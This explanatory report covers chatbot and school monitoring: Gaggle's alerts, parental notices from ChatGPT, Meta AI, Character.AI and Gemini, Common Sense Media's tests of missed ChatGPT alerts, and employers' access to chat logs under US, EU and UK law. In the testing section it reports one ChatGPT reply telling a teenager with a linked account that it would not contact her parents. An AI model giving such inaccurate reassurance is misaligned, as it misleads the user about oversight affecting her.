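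A false alarm rate of two-thirds would be tolerable if the remaining alerts saved lives and the mistakes did little harm. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver told reporters that families often don't know what their child is going through, and that alerts give the school a way to reach them. One of her colleagues welcomes even the mistaken alerts as a chance to meet pupils she doesn't know.

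The harm a mistake does depends on who responds. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl in 2023 after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing Mexicans that she had typed to friends. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the product, which he intends as an early warning. Lurye notes that state law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to police immediately. The company can't control that law, but a school should consider it when deciding whether to buy the software.

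Even a correct alert can cause harm or have no effect. The software might have helped to save a child in each of the 72 hospitalisations in Polk County, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember such hospitalisations as traumatic. Owasso received 168 alerts about harassment in the year that one of its pupils died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Owasso already had enough information, and more alerts would not have helped unless somebody acted on them.

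### Pupils who know that someone is watching

In the investigation's clearest case of help, a middle-school pupil near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately wrote messages on a monitored account. The district's former superintendent said the pupil knew a member of staff was reading the messages and wrote them to ask for help. The software worked here because the pupil used it to disclose something. A chatbot that openly reports to someone could likewise help a teenager who wants an adult to know something but can't face saying it.

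Other pupils reacted by hiding things from the software. The Vancouver counsellor said pupils find a workaround once they know it is flagging them. In Owasso, Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. These are a few people's accounts, so they can't show how common either reaction is.

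Monitoring can do harm even when people don't know about it. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised pupils confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, not knowing that the school was testing the monitoring software Gaggle. The software then passed a pupil's private disclosure to school officials. After hearing about this and about an alert that had revealed to an unsupportive family that a pupil was LGBTQ, the school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff in a survey had found it helpful.

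When the reporters asked the Vancouver school district for records about the monitoring, it accidentally gave them almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, many of them about depression, eating disorders or abuse. Gaggle had stored the screenshots at links that needed no password so that staff could open them quickly at night. It has since limited access without a password to the first 72 hours.

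### Chatbots in the classroom

The Vancouver documents included parts of pupils' role-play conversations with AI chatbots. A school can therefore read some of what a pupil types to a chatbot even if the chatbot's maker reports to nobody. If a chatbot tells a pupil who can see their conversation based only on its own settings, its answer would be wrong.

Some classroom chatbots, such as Khanmigo, are also designed to let teachers read pupils' conversations. This has an educational purpose that Gaggle lacks, since a transcript shows where a pupil went wrong with fractions, but it also shows personal remarks, such as her mentioning that she had no lunch.

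A teacher with access to the transcripts of 120 pupils who each chat for ten minutes a week would have 20 hours of conversation to read every week. Most of it will go unread, and a pupil who hints at something serious may believe that her teacher knows and has decided to do nothing. Schools that want to catch such remarks will probably have to rely on software, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

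*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes how Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot for schools, screens everything pupils type for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. When the screening program finds one, the chatbot tells the pupil it is concerned and asks whether it has understood correctly. If she says yes, it asks what is happening, has her complete a questionnaire about severity, directs her to a crisis line and helps her write a safety plan, while the system emails and texts school staff. If she says no, a clinician employed by the company reads the chat within 24 hours to check.

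This seems better than a silent flag, because the pupil can correct a misunderstanding before it reaches her school and she learns at once that the chatbot has detected something. But a frightened pupil can say no and delay help by up to a day. The published evaluation compares pupils before and after they used the program, so it can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the chatbot's advice or of time passing.

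### What a trial would have to measure

School officials told Bryan and Lurye that they believe the software has saved lives but that they don't measure how well it works. Gaggle has claimed to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) criticises this figure because the company designed the measure itself. A count of serious alerts can't show how many of those pupils would have died without the software, or how many would have found help another way.

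*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), a RAND report, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and no comprehensive study of how monitoring affects youth suicide. School staff and clinicians did, however, describe cases in which an alert had helped. RAND researchers also wrote in *Time* that studies had not examined how often the software raises false alarms or misses pupils at risk, and that nobody had documented how schools and police respond or what happens to the pupils.

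A trial could fill much of this gap by introducing the software in randomly chosen schools first and in the others a year later. Randomly choosing individual pupils would work less well, because they share documents and warn each other. The comparison schools should get something useful for the same money. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, about as much as one extra counsellor, so schools need to know whether the software does more good than the counsellor would.

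Researchers could learn very little about whether monitoring software prevents suicide from deaths alone. If 10 in every 100,000 pupils died by suicide each year, a group of 500,000 unmonitored pupils would have about 50 deaths a year. If the software prevented a fifth of them, a monitored group of the same size would have about 40, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. A trial would also need to count suicide attempts and emergency treatment, and it would have to use hospital records because unmonitored schools would have no alerts to compare.

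Researchers would also need to find the pupils whom the software missed, perhaps through confidential interviews with a random sample of each group. They should record what adults did after each alert, including whether they involved the police, and ask pupils anonymously whether they had looked for help online or told an adult about a problem. Otherwise, if pupils had merely stopped writing about suicide, researchers could wrongly conclude that fewer of them were suicidal.

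Trials of parental apps would need a different design, because parents who want an app differ from those who don't. Researchers could recruit parents who had already decided to get one and make a random half of them wait six months, so that both groups were equally worried. A third group could get an app that sends only alerts, to test whether full transcripts add anything. The most useful measurement might be how much the teenagers told their parents six months later, because parents would know less overall if an app revealed one secret but the teenagers stopped talking to them.

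## Alerts to parents from chatbots

Parents could hear what their children said to a talking toy years before ChatGPT existed. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll that went on sale in 2015, recorded children while they held down a button on its belt. It sent the recordings to the company ToyTalk, whose software chose the doll's replies. Parents could play the recordings through an online account.

For *Toys that Listen* (2017), Emily McReynolds and colleagues interviewed children and their parents and watched them use Hello Barbie and a talking toy dinosaur. The children often didn't realise that anyone else might hear what they said to the toy. Their parents worried about privacy and had ideas about what controls such toys should have.

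Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots mostly tell parents much less than ToyTalk did. They still have to decide what to tell a parent and whether to let the child know.

### How ChatGPT alerts a parent

If the 15-year-old who skips lunch and her father want to link their ChatGPT accounts, either can send the invitation, but both have to opt in (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. A girl whose parents have separated may therefore have to choose which of them would hear about a crisis. Linking turns the alerts on by default, although they may take a few hours to start working.

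Software then looks for signs of danger in what she types. If it finds any, a small, specially trained team reviews the situation, and OpenAI contacts the parent if the team sees signs of acute distress, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains. The company expected some false alarms but thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

The father may get an email, a text message or a notification on his phone. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may link to sources of support. OpenAI's support staff can't give him the transcript. The company suggests that he ask about his daughter's immediate safety and listen without judgment.

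The girl's father knows that something is wrong, but she decides how much to explain. He can't tell whether she made a passing remark or has a plan, and if she says it was nothing, he has no way to check. OpenAI's reviewers presumably have to read at least part of the conversation, so they may know more about what she said than he does.

Either the daughter or her father can unlink the accounts, which stops the alerts. If she does it, her father is notified. The notice might worry him as much as an alert would, but he doesn't learn why she wanted to unlink them. The link also ends when OpenAI identifies her as 18 or older, and the company tells them both.

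### Violence and eating disorders

The alerts covered only self-harm at first. In July 2026, OpenAI extended them to cases where it shuts down a linked account over violent threats or acts of violence (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). It has since begun notifying parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account because of a serious concern about violence, although some families don't have these notices yet.

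A notice about violence has a different purpose from an alert about self-harm, because the person in danger may be someone other than the teenager. The parent also learns from it that OpenAI has already taken action on the account, which the teenager has probably noticed. The company says these cases may go through a different review than self-harm cases do.

OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 on 18 August and promised to alert parents about eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The alerts started on 10 September, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a test report by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families.

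Before sending an alert about eating, reviewers must identify behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern. This standard seems lower than the "serious" concern that OpenAI requires for self-harm, and three weeks of skipped lunches might meet it. ChatGPT can't examine the girl, so OpenAI has some reason to alert a parent sooner than a doctor would. Her father might then hear about her eating from OpenAI before anyone who has met her tells him.

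### A contact whom the user chooses

Under the trusted-contact scheme, adults choose a person whom ChatGPT may alert, such as a friend, relative or carer. That person has a week to accept, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

When ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, it also encourages the user to reach out to that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation, much as a good doctor would with an adolescent. OpenAI tries to finish the human review within an hour.

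The 15-year-old has fewer choices, since she can invite a parent or guardian but not an aunt or a school counsellor. OpenAI's description of parental controls also doesn't mention warning her that an alert may be coming. Parents' legal responsibility for their children is a good reason to choose them over other adults as contacts, but a weaker reason not to warn her.

The best argument against warning teenagers about an alert is that a frightened teenager might unlink the accounts or hurt herself before a parent reads it. But OpenAI decided to warn adults even though a suicidal adult might also act quickly. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to tell Californian children about such alerts, so OpenAI will probably have to build a warning for teenagers anyway.

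### Meta, Character.AI and Google

| Product | When the parent hears | What the parent learns | What the company tells the teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, linked account | After a serious safety concern or action over violence | Type of concern and any action on the account | She agrees to the link; no described warning of each alert |
| Meta AI, topics | Whenever the parent looks | Up to ten broad topics from the past week | She can see the same topics |
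| Meta AI, alerts | After signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | That she may be at risk, without the exact message | No notice described in the announcement |
| Character.AI | Weekly, if she invites the parent | Time spent and characters used | She sets up the report herself |
| Google's Gemini | Not yet | Nothing from her chats | Unreleased text would tell her that alerts are on |

Parents learn very little about any one question from Meta's topics. In Meta's example, a parent whose teenager asks how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him would see "Relationships". A request for an easy after-school snack appears as "Lifestyle". The girl's skipped lunches might appear under that heading or under "Health and Well-being", and neither would give her father much reason to worry. Meta advises parents to look at the topics together with their teenager, which would at least give her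 a chance to explain.

Alerts reach fewer parents but give them more information. Meta introduced them in July for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and promised them worldwide by the end of the year (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). A dedicated AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even in subtle terms, and a person reviews every conversation it flags. Constantin's *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (2026) reports that the alert leaves out the exact message but includes expert advice on how to raise the subject.

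If the reviewers can't tell what the teenager meant, Meta alerts the parent anyway. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms, but its reviewers must first find a serious concern. A teenager who types a bleak song lyric is therefore probably more likely to trigger an alert on Instagram than on ChatGPT. But Meta announced its alerts only for suicide and self-harm, so it might not alert the parents of a girl with an eating disorder unless she also mentions hurting herself.

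Alerts can reach only parents who have set up supervision. Meta reported in April 2026 that the number of US teenagers enrolled in supervision had more than doubled in a year, but that growth rate doesn't show how many teenagers are still not enrolled.

On Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, a parent receives a weekly report only if their teenager invites them to (ConductAtlas, *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool*). When the company launched the report, parents had already sued it at least twice over harm to their children (Axios, *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"*, 2025). The report lists the teenager's average daily time on the platform, the characters they use most and the time spent with each, but it includes none of the conversations (Waters, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025).

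A father who reads that his daughter spends three hours a day with one character learns about a habit that a list of topics would not show, but he can't tell from this whether she is in danger. If she is keeping something from him, she is unlikely to invite him to see the report.

Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The change removed most of the activity that a report to parents could cover. Teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, and parents can still see reports of their activity, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

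ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) notes that Anthropic restricts its consumer chatbot, Claude, to adults and disables accounts that appear to belong to minors. The company therefore does not have to choose between keeping a teenager's confidence and alerting her parents, but she gets no help from Claude and may take her question to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

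Google lets parents control access to its chatbot, Gemini, and filters what Gemini tells minors. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Google still had no way to alert parents about a chat. But Schenck found text for a future feature in the code of Google's Android app. The text would tell teenagers that safety notifications are on and that a parent will be notified if Gemini detects chats about self-harm. Google may never release the feature.

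Schenck wonders whether this notice would stop teenagers from mentioning their struggles at all. The survey of girls at Wisconsin clinics suggests that it would stop some of them. Hiding the alerts would mostly postpone the problem, as hiding monitoring apps does. Google does tell teenagers in advance and in plain words what their parents would hear about, roughly as a doctor does at the start of a visit.

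On 1 December Google launched Ask Family Link, an assistant for parents. It uses Gemini to help them adjust parental controls and understand their children's screen time (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*). The parent is the user, and the child is only the person the parent asks about.

### Testing ChatGPT's alerts

When ChatGPT for Teens came out, Common Sense Media asked, in Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, how many families had linked their accounts, how quickly alerts arrived and how often the system missed a teenager in trouble. OpenAI had consulted the organisation about these controls, and Torney called them "a good starting point" when they launched in 2025.

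Its testers then looked for some of the answers themselves.

| Accounts tested | What the testers typed | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new, free accounts with no chat history | Explicit disclosures in every conversation, which lasted from under five minutes to an hour | None |
| A paid account for a 13-year-old, before the August launch | 990 prompts over several weeks; psychiatrists had judged that 541 called for crisis resources | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
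| Another paid account for a 13-year-old, after the launch | 450 prompts, of which 251 called for crisis resources | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |

The testers linked every account to a parent's. They played four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17 on the new accounts. One was suicidal, one cut herself and two had eating disorders. The teenagers were open about their problems from the first few messages, and the conversations became more serious as they went on.

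The fact that none of the twelve accounts produced an alert is informative, even though the sample is small. If the system caught a quarter of such conversations, it would have only about a 3% chance of missing all twelve.

OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can start, and it updated its help page, which hadn't mentioned a delay before the test. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. OpenAI's reply still weakens the result. If only six accounts had been linked for long enough, a system that caught a quarter of the conversations would miss all six about 18% of the time. A parent who links accounts during a bad evening would also want to know about the delay.

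Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than the severity of any one message. If so, a girl who has spent months using ChatGPT for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without setting off an alert.

The tests don't establish this explanation. The accounts that produced alerts were paid, while the others were free, so they differed in more than history. Common Sense Media says the accounts behind the later alerts had been in use for weeks, but one of those alerts is dated 28 August, three days after that round of testing began. The other, about disordered eating, is dated 11 September. OpenAI switched on alerts of that kind on 10 September, so no earlier conversation about eating could have triggered one, however old the account was. Reviewers might also have suspected a test when a new account immediately described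 a crisis.

The two longer tests don't give a rate of missed alerts either, because many of the prompts that called for crisis resources were about conditions such as psychosis or drug use, which OpenAI's alerts don't cover, and one alert might reasonably be enough for a whole conversation. But the later alerts were not repeated even though the conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating continued. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell how long ago the child had written.

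Alerts seemed to arrive faster after the launch, but there were only two in each period. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, in which case no difference could be attributed to the teen version. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers did not try voice mode or group chats. The organisation did not calculate how closely its reviewers agreed, which matters for its judgments of ChatGPT's replies but hardly affects a count of alerts.

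Faster alerts are possible. When Common Sense Media tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT, and their users presumably expect to talk about mental health, so false alarms may be easier to avoid.

Even if no alert goes out, ChatGPT can encourage a teenager to talk to her parents herself. On 201 prompts that called for crisis resources, the share of replies that encouraged her to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% before the launch to 94% after it, while the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. One reply told a teenager with a linked account that ChatGPT would not contact her parents.

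Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the protections work. It also wants OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long an alert should take to arrive, and to include the time and more details of the conversation in each one. Including the time would help parents a great deal with almost no loss of privacy for the teenager. More details would reduce the teenager's privacy further, and he or she might confide less as a result.

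OpenAI warns that the alerts may not identify every concern, and the tests suggest that even an hour of explicit conversation may produce no alert.

### What parents want to hear about

OpenAI and Meta designed their alerts for serious danger, but many parents would like to hear about much less serious things. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 short exchanges between a child and a chatbot. A language model wrote a pool of 160 exchanges, which the researchers reduced to 66 distinct ones. Four other parents rated the 66, and the researchers kept 12 that the raters found realistic but disagreed about.

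In one of the study's 12 exchanges, a child asks the chatbot for a cruel joke to use on a classmate. In others, a child wants to get around a school's website filter or tells the chatbot, "I love you." The chatbot's replies mostly look sensible. None of the exchanges is about suicide or an eating disorder, so the study doesn't show how parents would want to be told about those.

In a study of 24 parents, 20 worried that a child might mean harm by a question, and many reacted more strongly to the question than to the chatbot's answer. Parents could ask for more than one kind of report. Twenty wanted alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of teenagers tended to prefer alerts. Each parent usually wanted the same kind of report for every exchange, so the child's age and personality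 seemed to matter more than the subject.

These parents wanted alerts at a much lower threshold than OpenAI and Meta use, so their preference for alerts is not clear support for what the companies have built. OpenAI would not normally alert a parent to cruel jokes or attempts to break school rules, so a father who expects those alerts may take silence to mean that his daughter has asked nothing worrying.

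Many of the parents also wanted the chatbot to do more before anyone sent a report. Fourteen wanted it to ask what the child meant, and ten wanted it to refer the child to a parent or other family member. A child who asks how to open a door without a key may be locked out of the house, and the chatbot could find this out by asking, without sending an alert.

Some parents thought safety should come before privacy. Others imagined monitoring their children less as they grew up, so that an older child could ask for help with something sensitive without fearing that a parent would read it. The researchers did not ask any children. They also acknowledge that the examples may have made parents think more about some problems than they would in everyday life. Of the 21 parents whose children had used a chatbot, ten had neither monitored nor adjusted that use.

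Driscoll and colleagues suggest making privacy the default and requiring parents to give a purpose and a time limit when they want to see more. After an alert about eating, for example, the girl's father might get a month of summaries of her conversations about food. She would know about the change, and the summaries would stop once the concern had passed. None of the products described here works this way. The proposal would depend on the company holding the father to his time limit, since a worried parent has an obvious reason to ask for another month.

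## The employer as overseer

An employer that buys a chatbot for its staff can often get everything they type, whether or not it concerns work, while parents with a linked ChatGPT account get at most a few lines about a crisis. An employee who asks the chatbot how to tell his manager about his drinking may therefore be disclosing it to the company by asking.

### What the employer can see

OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns people whose employer runs their ChatGPT account that an administrator may be able to access, export, keep and delete their prompts, uploaded files and chat history. OpenAI advises them to use a personal account for anything outside work. But a company may later take control of an account that an employee set up and manages himself, for example by claiming its email domain, and the administrator may then gain access to the data in it.

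Few people in a large company hold these powers. For Claude, only one person, the "Primary Owner", can switch on the system that retrieves employees' chats, and ordinary administrators don't see the settings page, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*.

| | ChatGPT Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer can retrieve | Conversations, files and saved memories | Prompts, answers, saved memories and files that Copilot used | Chats, files and transcripts of many coding and agent sessions |
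| How long it lasts | 30 days in the compliance logs, longer if the company copies them | As long as the company's retention policy sets; memories last until someone deletes them | Indefinitely by default |
| Chats the employee hides or deletes | The logs include PIN-locked chats | Deleting a chat leaves any memory that Copilot formed from it | Exports include incognito chats; the text of deleted chats is gone |

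Claude's "incognito" mode keeps a chat out of an employee's own history, but Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that on business plans the company's data exports include it. Deleting an ordinary chat protects him better. The employer can still see that the chat existed and when he deleted it, but Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that nobody can recover the text. The company may already have copied it, though.

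Microsoft keeps Copilot prompts and answers in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. The audit log records who used Copilot, when and in which program, but not the text of the conversation, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee. An investigator can read the text by searching the mailbox, as lawyers do when they collect evidence. One search option adds whatever else the employee and Copilot wrote in the same conversation within 12 hours of each match, so a search for a client's name could also return an unrelated question about the employee's health.

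Employees of small firms may find it hard to learn who can read their chats. On the ChatGPT Business plan, colleagues don't automatically see each other's conversations and the workspace has no data export, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. But OpenAI's warning about administrators covers that plan too. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to OpenAI's privacy terms for business customers in May 2026 that lets administrators view, export and delete conversations that only users could view under the old terms.

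### Automatic flags

Most of these records sit unread unless there is a dispute or an investigation, but flags bring some to a reviewer's attention immediately. Microsoft's Communication Compliance tool checks Copilot prompts and answers for things like threatening language or confidential data. When it finds a match, a reviewer sees the full text of the message. The tool hides usernames by default, but a prompt can easily identify its writer, for example if she mentions being the only woman on her team.

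The reviewer can notify the employee, escalate the matter, download the message or open a legal case, according to Microsoft's *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps*. A company can also have Microsoft's tool collect every AI prompt for review. For a further fee, the tool can cover other companies' chatbots that employees open in a browser, so even a personal account on a work laptop may not be private. Another Microsoft tool can use risky prompts to raise an employee's "insider risk level", which can lead to automatic restrictions on what the employee can do.

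If 5,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day and the software wrongly flags one prompt in a thousand, reviewers will have 100 false alarms to read every day. A Microsoft setup guide rates the effect on staff as low because monitoring is "transparent to users", a phrase that in computing often means users don't notice it.

### What each side wants

Employers have good reasons to keep records. Samsung banned staff from using outside chatbots in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Banks must keep many business communications, and US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion in recent years for failing to keep staff messages sent through private apps. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve evidence. The company also pays for the work and usually owns it. OpenAI tells business customers that they own the prompts and the answers.

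The employee has reason to want privacy mostly on subjects where the company may be his opponent. He may want to ask the assistant about his health, a complaint against his manager, joining a union or finding another job. The employer could use what it learned against him, so he might reasonably prefer to decide when it finds out.

The employer's reasons often justify less access than it has. Software can warn or block an employee who tries to paste credit card numbers into a chatbot, and nobody has to read what he asked it about his drinking. A duty to preserve evidence requires the company to store chats, but not to let managers browse them. Ownership is the weakest of the three reasons, since owning the phone on an employee's desk has never settled whether a company may listen to her calls.

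### What monitoring does to workers

Employers often justify monitoring by saying that it improves performance. The theory is that an employee who knows more about his own effort than his boss does will work less hard unless someone checks. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 independent samples from 63 studies and did not find the improvement they expected.

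| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others.

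The correlations also varied around these averages. Monitoring was unrelated to stress in laboratory studies, but the correlation was 0.16 in real workplaces. When the system gave workers feedback on their performance, the correlation with stress rose to 0.27 and the correlation with job satisfaction fell to −0.31. Performance still showed no clear gain in either case.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people and reached similar conclusions. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and they found that it increases stress whatever form it takes. The two teams drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent experiments would be. Ravid and colleagues also found that workers have more positive attitudes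 when employers monitor more openly and less invasively, which is a practical reason to tell staff about the logs.

Much of this evidence is old or comes from unusual jobs. Half the studies Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and field research has concentrated on call centres. Call-centre workers know the company counts their calls, but office workers may forget that a log exists. The studies also measured how people worked and felt, so they can't show which questions people stop asking.

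Monitoring is linked to counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or deliberately working slowly, but this could be because employers monitor staff who already misbehave. Chase Thiel and colleagues tested this in *Stripped of Agency*. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. They then gave about 200 other employees tasks on which they could cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more.

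Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a loss of responsibility. Monitored workers were more likely to feel that whoever was watching them was responsible for their conduct, though workers who thought their employer treated them fairly were less likely to react this way. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the survey, but cheating on a short task is different from breaking rules in a job one wants to keep. The experiment also isn't fully independent of the meta-analysis, because Siegel and colleagues included Thiel's work in their average.

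### When the employer watches how people use AI

A chatbot log shows an employer what its staff asked and how much help they needed. David Almog tested how people react to this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025). He hired 450 American remote workers to categorise images with an AI system's recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would help decide whether the workers got more work. When the evaluator could see how much the workers relied on the AI, the workers followed its recommendations less often and did the job worse.

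This happened even though the workers knew that the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. They feared that relying on it would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. Other research suggests that such fears are reasonable. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif and colleagues found that people judge coworkers who use AI to be lazier and less competent than those who use other kinds of help.

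The workers in Almog's study were on short contracts with an employer they didn't know, so the effect may be smaller among permanent staff whose boss wants them to use AI. An employer that rewards heavy use might instead lead staff to write pointless prompts. In either case, publishing each person's usage seems a poor way to find out who works well with a chatbot.

Monitoring meant to improve security can also weaken it. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, more than half of employees who used AI at work admitted to hiding it. If an employee puts a confidential spreadsheet into a free chatbot on his phone because he dislikes the company's logs, the company has less protection than if it had never monitored him. Nobody seems to have measured how often logging causes this.

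### American law

The federal wiretap law forbids intercepting a message in transit, with exceptions that cover most employers. Interception is legal if one party consents, and a company may also listen through its own equipment in the ordinary course of business. A federal appeals court limited these exceptions in *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983). Carmie Watkins sold advertising by phone and knew that her employer monitored sales calls. A supervisor listened while she told a friend about a job interview elsewhere. The court held that the company could listen to a personal call only long enough to learn that it was personal.

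Watkins would probably have less protection if she asked a company chatbot to improve her CV, because an employer that reads a log afterwards isn't intercepting anything. A separate part of the law protects stored messages, but it lets the service provider authorise access to them. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), another appeals court let an insurance company search an agent's email on its own server. Chatbot logs are usually stored on the AI company's servers, but the contract gives the employer access to them.

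New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use. The employee must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must post it where staff can see it. The law took effect in May 2022 and carries fines of up to $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. An employer can comply with one general sentence saying that it may monitor any electronic system at any time, without mentioning chatbots or who reads the logs.

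The National Labor Relations Act gives stronger protection to employees who act together to improve their working conditions. It covers most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union, but excludes supervisors. An employer may not spy on this activity or give the impression that it is doing so. One person's private question to a chatbot is probably not collective action. But the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, also protects a person who is preparing for group action, so asking a chatbot for help with a petition to colleagues might be protected.

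The protection has limits on company equipment. In 2019 the Board held that an employer may generally bar staff from using its email for anything but work, provided it doesn't single out union messages. In a 2022 memo, the Board's chief lawyer proposed presuming intrusive monitoring unlawful if it would discourage collective action, but her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. Flagging words like "union" would still be risky for an employer, though a log that happened to record such words would be easier to defend as long as no manager acted on them.

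### European and British law

European courts look more closely at why an employer reads private messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In 2007 it recorded his messages for more than a week. It then confronted him with 45 pages of them, including exchanges with his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life, and dismissed him.

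In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. An employer's rules, it held, "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The court told national judges to consider:

- whether the employer told the employee in advance that it might monitor him, and how
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
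- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading messages than for recording that someone sent them
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- whether he had adequate safeguards, especially against the employer reading messages without warning him first

A company could probably satisfy these conditions if it told staff about its chatbot logs and opened them only to investigate a leak. A company that searched the logs for signs of drinking would find it much harder, even if its policy banned personal questions. Bărbulescu won his case even though he had broken such a ban.

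In Britain, the ICO's guidance on monitoring workers (2023) applies similar ideas through data protection law. Employers should tell workers what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive method that works, and assess the risks first if monitoring is likely to be intrusive. Covert monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime. Health information needs extra justification, and an employer can't predict when someone will mention an illness to a chatbot.

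The ICO also considers consent a poor legal basis for monitoring, because workers can rarely refuse freely. OpenAI's *Service terms* make the business customer responsible for obtaining all the consents it needs from its staff. A signed form may satisfy those terms, but if staff couldn't freely refuse to sign, the employer would normally need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the worker's privacy.

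The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system on them. An ordinary office chatbot would not usually count as high-risk, but software that evaluates employees' performance or behaviour from their prompts probably would. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Data protection law already requires employers to tell workers how their data is used.

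The other rule, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban therefore usually covers a system that detects stress in an employee's voice, but not one that detects it in the words he types. The words may reveal more, so the ban's scope doesn't closely match the harm.

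People who find work through apps such as Uber have wider protection under a separate EU directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It bars these platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union, and no equivalent rule covers office staff.

### A question about a manager

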